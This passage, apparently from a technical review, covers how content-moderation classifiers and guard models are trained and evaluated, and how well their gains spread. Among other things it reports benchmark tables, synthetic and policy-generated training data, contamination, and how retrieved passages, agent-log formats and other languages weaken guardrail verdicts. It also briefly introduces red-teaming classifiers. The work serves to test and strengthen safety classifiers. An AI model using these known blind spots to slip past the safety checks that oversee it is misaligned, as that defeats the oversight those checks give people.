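| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 (4th) | 0.940 (3rd) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 (5th) | 0.935 (4th) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.722 (6th) | 0.886 (5th) |
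| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.690 (7th) | 0.862 (7th) |

All seven models were trained on Reflection's policy or given it in the prompt. With the original labels, a model lost points when it applied that policy correctly but the dataset's label followed a different policy and disagreed. The filtered comparison is fairer in this respect. Shieldstral probably gained the least because its verdicts were closer to the datasets' definitions of harm than to the policy in its prompt.

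The filtering also introduced a bias, because DeepSeek and GLM helped filter the test items and were then scored on those that remained. An item that both models got wrong was likely to be removed. This bias can't fully explain their gains, since Qwen3.8-27B gained about as much and took no part in the filtering. But the top four models are now within 0.007 of each other, which is too close to rank them when two of the four helped filter the test.

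*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes Google's image classifier, similarly kept only the images from a public test set that closely fitted Google's policies, relabelled them under those policies and compared its model with others. This comparison is useful to a developer who wants to enforce Google's policies. A developer with different rules should relabel a sample under their own, using people or models that aren't part of the comparison, and check whether the ranking is the same with the original labels. If a classifier leads only after its maker has relabelled the test, its lead may come mostly from matching its maker's view of what counts as harmful.

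## Training data and written policies that improve a whole category

A developer whose classifier misses many veiled threats needs a change that also works on threats nobody has listed. The developer can improve the labelled examples if the classifier learned its rules from them, or improve the written policy if the classifier receives one with each input. Some recent systems combine the two by using a written policy to produce the training examples.

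### Finding examples worth labelling

Markov and colleagues described in unusual detail how training data affected each category in OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, which is old and small by current standards. Random sampling alone would have given them very few violations to label.

They therefore used the current version of the classifier to help choose what people labelled. In each round, it scored a large random sample of prompts, and the team selected some of them in three ways:

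- They chose some at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic.
- They chose some that scored above a threshold in a category, because these were likely violations.
- They chose some with scores closest to 0.5, because the classifier was least certain about them.

Annotators labelled the selection, the team retrained the classifier, and the new version scored the next sample. Researchers call this active learning.

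To test this, the team trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 newly labelled prompts from a pool of 500,000. One classifier got prompts chosen by active learning and the other got random ones.

| Category | Share of random prompts | Share of prompts chosen by active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
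| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

Across all eight categories, active learning found violating content 10 to 22 times as often as random sampling. About 40% of the prompts it selected broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. On a separate set of test prompts, the classifier trained on the actively selected prompts also improved more in every category than the one trained on random prompts.

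This loop mostly finds content the classifier already partly recognises, so a classifier that gave all veiled threats low scores could go through many rounds without getting much better at them. Red-teaming can supply some of the missing examples, and developers can write or generate others.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

OpenAI generated its first examples of self-harm and graphic violence with GPT-3, because public datasets contained very few. The prompts came from templates with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator, the type of text and a word the text had to include. The self-harm template also told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", so the classifier couldn't learn to depend on it.

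The classifier gave high hate scores to the bare names of some groups, a shortcut like the one with "all immigrants". To correct this, the team used a different kind of synthetic example. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless.

These pairs help because they remove an easy but wrong rule. If "selfish" appears only in hateful training examples, a classifier can label those examples correctly by flagging the word. That rule fails once the word also describes blankets. But a classifier could still label every pair correctly by flagging any mention of a group, so the training data also needs neutral sentences about groups. With all of these examples, the classifier has to use the insult and its target together.

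### What each kind of data added

Markov and colleagues then measured what each data source contributed. They started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, including the pairs, and finally 60,000 labelled prompts from OpenAI's own traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's traffic.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus labelled traffic |
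|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Mean of all eight categories | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped with hate, the problem the pairs addressed. They did little for self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. The labelled traffic raised the score in every category, and in seven of the eight by more than the synthetic data had. This is partly because the test data also came from OpenAI's traffic. The experiment doesn't show how well the labelled traffic would have worked without the synthetic examples, because the team added it last.

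The synthetic examples lowered the graphic violence score under the first method, but raised it from 0.453 to 0.507 under another. In that version of the experiment, the team also used 100,000 unlabelled prompts from OpenAI's traffic and trained the classifier to rely on features that didn't reveal whether a text came from public data or from users. When the only labelled data was public, this method also raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When the training data included labelled traffic, the method made little difference to self-harm (0.621 and 0.632) and slightly lowered the score for hate.

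More synthetic data did not always help. OpenAI's classifier got worse when the team added twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones. The team had given most of the synthetic examples the label requested in the prompt, without checking the text. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but many of those studies started with only a handful of labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set, and the team suspected that wrong labels in the new data had caused the decline.

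### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier that takes the policy as input doesn't need new examples every time the rules change. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The developer supplies a policy and the content to judge, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict in the format the policy specifies.

The models follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy.

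OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with others on three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for all of them. The other two used OpenAI's 2022 test set and ToxicChat, a set of users' questions to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
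|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model can score 46.3% and still judge most individual policies correctly. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The last row is the general-purpose model that OpenAI turned into gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Training it to follow policies added about 14 points on the first test and under 3 points on each of the others, so the training seems to have helped most when the model had to distinguish between several policies.

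OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, so a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. The published tables don't include such a classifier, so they don't show how large the difference is. The second limitation is that reasoning about every input takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning.

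A model that reads policies also must not flag harms that the current policy doesn't cover. A forum for horror writers might allow descriptions of injuries, but a model with a fixed definition of violence could flag them anyway. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained with changing sets of rules to avoid this. On a test where the policy varied, its most careful mode followed the policy 74% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

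### One changed sentence

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and a few short examples near the boundary between the two. It advises against words like "usually" and says the policy should specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides policies for protecting teenagers that developers can use instead of writing their own from scratch.

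Even a clear policy sentence can have unintended effects. Suppose a hobby forum's policy says, "Promotion that nobody asked for is spam." One seller gets around this by replying to questions with links to his own shop, so the moderators replace the sentence with "Any post with a link to a shop is spam." The posts below are invented, and the verdicts assume the model applies each sentence literally.

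| Post | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "You asked about lamps? I sell them here: [link]" | Permitted | Spam |
| "I bought mine from this shop: [link]" (answering a question) | Permitted | Spam |
| "This shop never sent my order: [link]" | Permitted | Spam |
| "Buy my lamps! Message me for prices." | Spam | Permitted |

The new sentence catches the seller, but it also flags a helpful answer and a warning about a bad shop. It misses an advert that the old sentence caught, because that advert has no link. A better replacement might be "Posts that promote the writer's own shop are spam, even in reply to a question." This would label all four posts as the moderators probably want. It would also stop a member who has a lamp shop from answering "Does anyone here sell lamps?", so the moderators still have to decide whether to allow that.

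*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* measured how verdicts changed as models received fuller versions of Bluesky's policy. Two models gave the same verdict with every version on 95% and 96% of 1,000 random posts. About 1% of posts were permitted at first, flagged when the models also had Bluesky's general principles, and permitted again when they had the detailed rules too. That is about ten posts, in a sample where only about 27 violated the policy. On a platform with a million posts a day, the same rate would mean 10,000 changed verdicts a day.

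OpenAI suggests running a revised policy on content before adopting it. This test is most informative when a team runs the old and new policies on the same held-out cases and counts the errors fixed and the errors introduced, as it would for a retrained classifier. Held-out cases matter because a policy with a new exception for every reported mistake can end up working much like a blocklist, correct on each known post but no better on the rest of the category.

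OpenAI's early tests suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of about 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although it can give reasonable answers with 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

### Instructions compared with examples

A developer can also show a model past decisions instead of explaining the rules. The Bluesky study, published in September 2026, compared these two approaches on ModerationBench, its test set of 4,000 posts that the researchers labelled.

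The instructions had three parts: short definitions of each label, the general principles behind the policy, and detailed rules about what each label covers. The detailed rules made the biggest difference, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and improving F1 scores by up to 25%. For example, the short definition of "rude" covers crude language without a constructive purpose. The detailed rule adds that crude language about a situation, rather than a person or group, is allowed. This covers complaints about late trains, broken phones and many other situations without listing each one.

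For the other approach, the researchers gave the models the short definitions and ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, along with ten safe posts. The best examples were typical ones, with embeddings close to the average for their label. The table shows results on the 1,000 random posts.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
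| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Full instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Gemini did equally well with the two approaches, since a difference of 0.01 means nothing with so few violating posts. With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 found many more violations but also raised more false alarms, so the better choice for them depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Bluesky's own system had perfect precision on these posts but found only 12% of the violations, which gave it an F1 of 0.22.

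The choice of examples strongly affected the false positive rate on random posts. Across ten models, the rate was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% when the examples were the moderated posts most similar to the post under review. Many of the extra false positives were harmless posts that the models labelled "rude".

Gemma took about 6.5 times as long per post with examples as with written instructions, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much, largely because the models had to process the images in every example. A developer can also read and edit a written rule, whereas the model has to infer the rule from ten past decisions. If some of those decisions were wrong, the model may copy the mistakes. The researchers judged that about one in six posts in their sample of Bluesky's moderated content was actually permitted.

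The comparison has some limits. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers used a language model to write most of the detailed rules from a supplier's documentation. They also never gave the models the full instructions and the examples together, though OpenAI's guide recommends something close to that. The combination might have done better than either alone.

Detailed instructions work better with some models than others. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model the researchers compared it with scored 0.44. *Shieldstral* describes a model built to accept new policies and trained on 54.1 million samples, but in the Bluesky study the model flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13. The researchers' method may explain much of this. They asked the model ten questions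 about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any answer scored at least 0.5. If each question had an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of permitted posts would be wrongly flagged. A higher threshold might have helped a lot.

### Generating training data from a written policy

A team can keep the written policy and still have a fast classifier if it uses the policy to produce training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, explaining a high-school lesson is permitted but acquiring restricted chemicals is not.

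A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every item on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then creates more versions of each text, for example by translating or paraphrasing it, and the team trains the classifier on the resulting data. To cover a new kind of harm, the team can add a line to the constitution and generate new data.

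Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without data from the permitted list, while keeping a fixed collection of other harmless texts. Including the permitted list made the classifiers more than 40% better at resisting attempts to get around them. Although the list contains only harmless content, it probably helps because when a classifier gives harmless requests clearly lower scores, its developers can lower the threshold and catch more violations without raising more false alarms. In early experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by adding permitted categories that a previous version had wrongly flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that future training data could include examples aimed at the exact boundary between allowed and disallowed content.

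*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, pairs harmful content with similar harmless content throughout its training set. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and every harmful one has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The counterpart shares much of the vocabulary but is written from a legitimate angle such as law, history or journalism. Each harmful subcategory also lists the words it shares with legitimate uses and the uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it, such as fire investigation for arson. Of the 1.26 million training and test prompts, 48% are harmless prompts close to a boundary, 35% are harmful and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

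For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful prompt in each pair into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating the harmless counterparts too.

The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones on average across seven public test sets. Its average F1 of 90.9 was higher than that of any other open guard model in the comparison, including some over 30 times its size. However, its training prompts drew wording and style from the training portions of four of the test sets, so this is only a moderately strong test of how it handles unfamiliar content. The averages also don't show how much of the improvement came from the pairs.

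Written definitions can also help when relabelling existing data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a classifier for personal information, such as names and addresses. Its developers defined 12 categories and had GPT-5 Mini use the definitions to relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. The examples therefore share one set of definitions, although the labels still depend on how well GPT-5 Mini applied them. When the developers found repeated mistakes in samples of its labels, they revised the definitions.

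*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines, with each rule settling a borderline case. The classifier's prompts, the annotators' guidelines and the test cases all come from this document. This keeps them consistent, but a mistake in the document could appear in both the training labels and the test labels, and the classifier would then get a high score for repeating it. At least part of the test should therefore come from real content, labelled by people who can question the definition.

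*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested a generated training set in this way at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The researchers wanted to detect off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot. They started with 250 real, harmless questions and a written definition of the allowed topics. One language model wrote off-topic questions, and another tried to tell them apart from real ones and explained what made them look fake. The researchers used these explanations to improve the first model's prompt, then trained a small classifier on the 250 real questions and 250 generated ones.

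The test had 200 real questions with human labels. The small classifier scored 0.66 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic questions. GPT-5.2, which received instructions instead of training, scored 0.45. A classifier trained on questions generated in a single pass, without the feedback, also scored 0.45, so having realistic examples seems to have mattered as much as the training.

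Only 46 of the test questions were off topic, so these scores are uncertain. GPT-5.2 also followed instructions written by another language model, and carefully revising them might have narrowed the gap. But the same method also beat GPT-5.2 at detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, by 0.92 to 0.73. For a narrow category with a clear definition, a few hundred realistic examples can make a small classifier better than a much larger model with a hastily written prompt.

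## Experiments on how far an improvement spreads

Researchers can test whether an improvement extends to content not covered in training by leaving out a whole pattern, such as every countdown threat. Some have done this with patterns, target groups, rules and whole datasets. Others have tested finished guard models on new prompts, formats and languages. The improvements usually carried over to inputs that resembled the training examples, but much less reliably to other content.

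### Training on part of HateCheck

HateCheck suits this kind of experiment because every case has a label for the pattern it tests, and most have a label for the group they mention. Its 29 patterns fall into 11 classes. The negation class, for example, contains hateful sentences that negate something positive and harmless sentences that negate something hateful.

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained one version of BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on about 25,000 labelled tweets and another on about 100,000. They then trained both versions further on HateCheck cases, leaving out one group, one pattern or one class at a time, and tested them on the cases they had left out.

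| Left out of training | Number of splits | Accuracy on the part left out |
|---|---|---|
| One target group | 7 | Rose the most |
| One pattern | 29 | Rose |
| One class of patterns | 11 | No significant change |

The paper's abstract describes the last result as a decrease, but the drop could easily be due to chance. If the training had no effect, a change at least that large would occur 72% of the time for one version and 17% for the other. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the training helped or hurt on classes it didn't cover.

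Improvement spreads easily between groups because HateCheck uses the same templates for all of them. A model that has learned to flag "I hate [group]" for six groups only has to treat a seventh name the same way. Leaving out a group keeps every scenario family in training. Leaving out a pattern is a harder test because each pattern has its own templates, but similar patterns usually remain. If the researchers leave out direct threats, for example, the training data still includes sentences saying that someone ought to harm the group. Leaving out the whole class removes those sentences too.

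The training also made both versions significantly worse on ordinary tweets. One reason was that HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters but no harmless sentences written that way. Before the training, one version classified a scholarship request tweeted with this spacing as harmless with 98% confidence. Afterwards, it classified the same tweet as hateful with 99% confidence. Training on some harmless sentences with the same spacing might have prevented this.

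### Mixing in ordinary data

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) looked for training methods that would do less damage. They used the same design, but with CheckList tests for three tasks outside content moderation: judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

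The most reliable method was to train a model on ordinary examples first, then on a mixture of ordinary examples and tests. The table shows results for the basic form of this method. Each score is the harmonic mean of the model's performance on ordinary data and its pass rate on the tests, so a model has to do well on both to get a high score.

| Task | Before training on tests | Tests of patterns in training | New pattern | New class | New type of test |
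|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Same meaning | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Finding answers | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on patterns that appeared in training. On new patterns, the gain ranged from 17 points on the first task to less than one on the third. On new classes, the change ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 4. Almost none of the improvement carried over when the researchers left out one of CheckList's three types of test.

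Leaving the ordinary examples out of the second stage could sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. On the answer-finding task, the share of these questions that the model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. The model still did very well on the test suite, so a team that looked only at those results would have thought it had improved. Some models trained this way had learned to give the first word or a full stop as the answer, which passed tests that only required the answer to stay the same.

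Training a model on only one of two contrasting patterns can also make it worse at the other. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes its meaning. Models trained on only one of these patterns tended to apply its label to both, and they could do worse on the missing pattern than models trained on neither. The same could happen in moderation if a team adds many veiled threats to its training data but no quotations of threats.

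For now, Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on such test suites. A team that does so anyway needs to test on other cases.

### Five examples of a new rule

When a platform adopts a new rule, its developers may have only a few examples of violations. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues at Google studied this problem in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023). They trained the large language model PaLM on four of the five rules in a dataset, then gave it five random examples of the fifth. They did this with two datasets, one of moral judgements about everyday actions and one of toxic comments.

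They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small set of numbers that the model receives with each input. The table shows the results for one rule from each dataset. AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate.

| Further training | Fairness (moral judgements, F1) | Threats (toxic comments, AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.71 |
| 5 examples of the new rule | 25.3% | 0.76 |
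| The same 5, plus 100 random examples from older rules | 25.3% | Not reported |
| The same 5, plus 100 similar examples from older rules | 37.3% | 0.89 |

Five examples alone were enough for several methods to improve on toxic comments, although Balashankar and colleagues conclude that no method they tried improved with so few. Their conclusion fits the moral judgements fairly well. Adding similar older examples helped much more in both datasets. Adding random ones made no difference for fairness, so the benefit came from the relevance of the examples rather than the amount of data. Counting shared words worked about as well as comparing embeddings for finding relevant examples.

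This suggests that old training data can help with a new rule if some of it resembles the new violations. But the toxic-comment rules overlapped. Comments that broke the obscenity rule often broke the general toxicity rule too (the correlation was 0.68), so the model had probably already been trained on a lot of relevant content. The method also helped with less closely related rules, but a rule about something completely unfamiliar would be a harder test.

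The results from PaLM and BERT are useful mainly as controlled experiments. Both models are old, and a modern guard model can often apply a new rule from a written description, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current classifiers perform.

### Guard models trained on one dataset

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) left whole datasets out of training. They trained three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a different collection of prompts, and tested every copy on all three collections. The table gives F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

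| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On each test set, the copy trained on the same collection scored 5 to 16 points higher than the other two. A team that tested only on its own collection would therefore overestimate how well the model would do on others.

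Unfamiliar content may explain only part of this gap, because the three collections also define "unsafe" differently. Relabelling all three test sets under one policy would separate the two effects.

The training method also affects how far an improvement spreads. Islam and colleagues had the model write the best case for calling a prompt safe and the best case for calling it unsafe, then decide between them. They also gave the final verdict more weight in training. When they trained on ToxicChat, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by only about 1 point on ToxicChat, but by 6 points on Aegis 2.0 and 4 on WildGuardMix. Testing only on ToxicChat would have missed most of the benefit. But when they trained on WildGuardMix, the method did 3 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ToxicChat.

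### Public prompts and new prompts

Guard models may have trained on public test prompts or very similar text, a problem called contamination. If so, their scores on public prompts may partly reflect memorisation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points less accurate on the new prompts. Young suggests that contamination may explain such gaps but says the results can't prove it.

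The public set also had a much larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. Accuracy depends on this share, so a model that rarely flags anything will score lower on the new set even if it detects harm equally well on both.

The last two columns below count only the harmful prompts and are estimates based on Young's totals. The final column gives ranges because the paper doesn't report separate results for the 10 harmless new prompts.

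| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop came almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts. Granite's much smaller drop probably has the same cause. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set.

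Granite caught only about half the harmful prompts in either set, so its small gap doesn't make it a good classifier. It explicitly allowed just 12.5% of the harmful prompts. For more than a third, it seems to have given no usable verdict, and it sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it.

The cause is unclear even for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, because the new prompts were also subtler. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of Young's look like ordinary work questions. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access a vendor database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, so the right label is less obvious.

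Differences in difficulty alone might produce gaps this large. Across all the models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly direct requests. On a public collection of real attempts to get around chatbots' safety rules, it was 57%. Both sets were available before the study, so the novelty of the prompts can't explain that difference.

A better experiment would vary novelty and difficulty separately. The researchers could collect direct and subtle prompts from public datasets, then write new prompts to match each kind. People who didn't know which prompts were new would rate how hard they were to judge, and each of the four groups would have the same share of harmless prompts. The results might look like this, with invented figures for recall:

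| | Direct prompts | Subtle prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 50% |
| New | 85% | 38% |

In this example, recall is 5 points lower on new prompts than on public ones when the prompts are direct, and 12 points lower when they are subtle. Recall is at least 40 points lower on subtle prompts than on direct ones, whether the prompts are public or new. Someone who compared only direct public prompts with subtle new ones would find a gap of 52 points and might wrongly attribute most of it to contamination.

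The researchers could check the matching with a classifier released before the public prompts were published. It can't have trained on either set, so if it also does worse on the new prompts, the new prompts are probably harder. To look for memorised wording, the researchers could test reworded versions of the public prompts that ask for the same thing just as openly. A large drop on those would be stronger evidence of contamination than the drop Young found.

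They would also need more prompts. With 145, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and several of the new categories have only 10 prompts each.

### The same request in a different setting

A classifier can also fail on familiar content when the surrounding text changes. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the user's question before answering. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless passages affect safety verdicts. They gave three Llama Guard models and two general-purpose OpenAI models 6,795 harmful questions, each with and without five added Wikipedia passages.

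Adding passages to users' questions changed 10.9% of the models' verdicts on those questions on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and random passages changed verdicts too, so neither the amount of text nor its relevance seems to be the main cause. When the models judged chatbots' replies instead, adding passages to the question changed 8.4% of verdicts.

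On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. The passages therefore mostly pushed the models towards "safe", causing more misses and fewer false alarms, much as a higher threshold would. If a classifier gives scores, its developers could probably offset part of the effect by choosing the threshold on inputs that include retrieved passages, but not all of it, because some verdicts changed the other way.

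She and her colleagues also told the models to ignore the passages. With this instruction, three of the five models changed fewer verdicts on questions, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

Logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, are a bigger change of format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, logs of one agent's actions and logs of several agents working together. They trained a small Qwen3Guard model to treat the different versions of a case alike, then tested it on three benchmarks whose log formats or written policies it had not been trained on. The table gives F1 scores.

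| Model | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs and a policy) | DynaBench (interactions and a policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard with policy training | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |

The original Qwen3Guard did well on ordinary prompts and replies but very badly on agent logs. Training on just 1,000 cases in several formats greatly improved its results on agent logs, and its average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points. The part of the training that aligned the versions mattered a great deal, since F1 on ATBench was only 42.58 without it.

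The policy training used new examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own training data. It raised the score on that benchmark by 5.5 points but added only 0.14 on ATBench and 0.39 on DynaBench. The DynaBench result is more surprising, because models must also apply a written policy there. The training seems to have helped with the kinds of policies in PolicyGuardBench, but hardly at all with following policies in general.

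PolicyGuard-4B, a model built to detect policy violations by agents, is a more extreme case. It had the highest score in the table on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on ATBench, although both benchmarks consist of agent logs.

Pham and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise familiar harms in new formats. This is a narrower kind of generalisation than handling entirely new kinds of harm, which they do not claim UniGuard can do.

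### The same request in another language

Translation is a useful test because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning much the same. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five classifiers on four datasets that together cover 18 languages. According to the paper, the developers seem to have trained all five on labelled English examples.

Every classifier did much better in some languages than in others. Two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian were the most consistent, but they also had large gaps. The smaller version flagged a question about breaking into a petrol station in English but missed it in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers translated the prompts in this dataset, so poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason.

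Both versions also flagged too many harmless prompts. The difference between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was largest in languages with less training data, such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

Some of the labels are doubtful. One dataset labels "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful, so a classifier that sensibly allows it is marked wrong. Labels like this make measured recall too low, but they don't explain why a classifier catches a clearly harmful question in one language and misses it in another.

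Vajjala mostly tested small models and didn't compare categories, so it remains possible that threat detection carries over between languages better than self-harm detection, or the reverse. A developer who improves a classifier on one category in English needs to test that category separately in every other language the platform supports.

### What to expect from a change

A team that trains its classifier on comments like "Nice place. Shame if something happened to it" can reasonably expect it to catch the same threat about a bakery or a car. It may also catch other hints about possible damage. The team shouldn't assume that it will catch countdowns, threats inside agent logs or threats in Thai. Good results on the training examples are almost no evidence of how the classifier will do on any of these, since even a model that had stopped working on ordinary questions could do well on tests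 that resemble its training data.

How quickly the benefit fades in current models is harder to determine. The most carefully controlled experiments used BERT. Modern guard models learn from far more text, so they may generalise better. Newer experiments often change several things at once, such as the content and the definition of harm. UniGuard's results suggest that some failures come from unfamiliar formats. These failures may be fairly easy to fix.

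A team can measure how far an improvement spreads in its own classifier by repeating the HateCheck experiment. The team leaves one pattern out of the training data, retrains the classifier, and checks recall and false positives on that pattern, then does the same for each of the others. For a category with 12 patterns, this takes 12 extra training runs, or 60 to 120 hours at the speed Microsoft estimates for its custom categories. If recall on countdown threats rises only when countdown threats are in the training data, the team knows it needs to collect more of them.

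## Red-teaming a classifier and using what it finds

A scenario set contains only the patterns its writers thought of. If nobody listed threats that work by showing knowledge of someone's routine, such as "You close at nine and walk home alone, don't you?", testing on the set can't show that the classifier misses them. In red-teaming, people or models look for such gaps by trying to write inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They usually see its verdicts as they go, so they can learn from each attempt.

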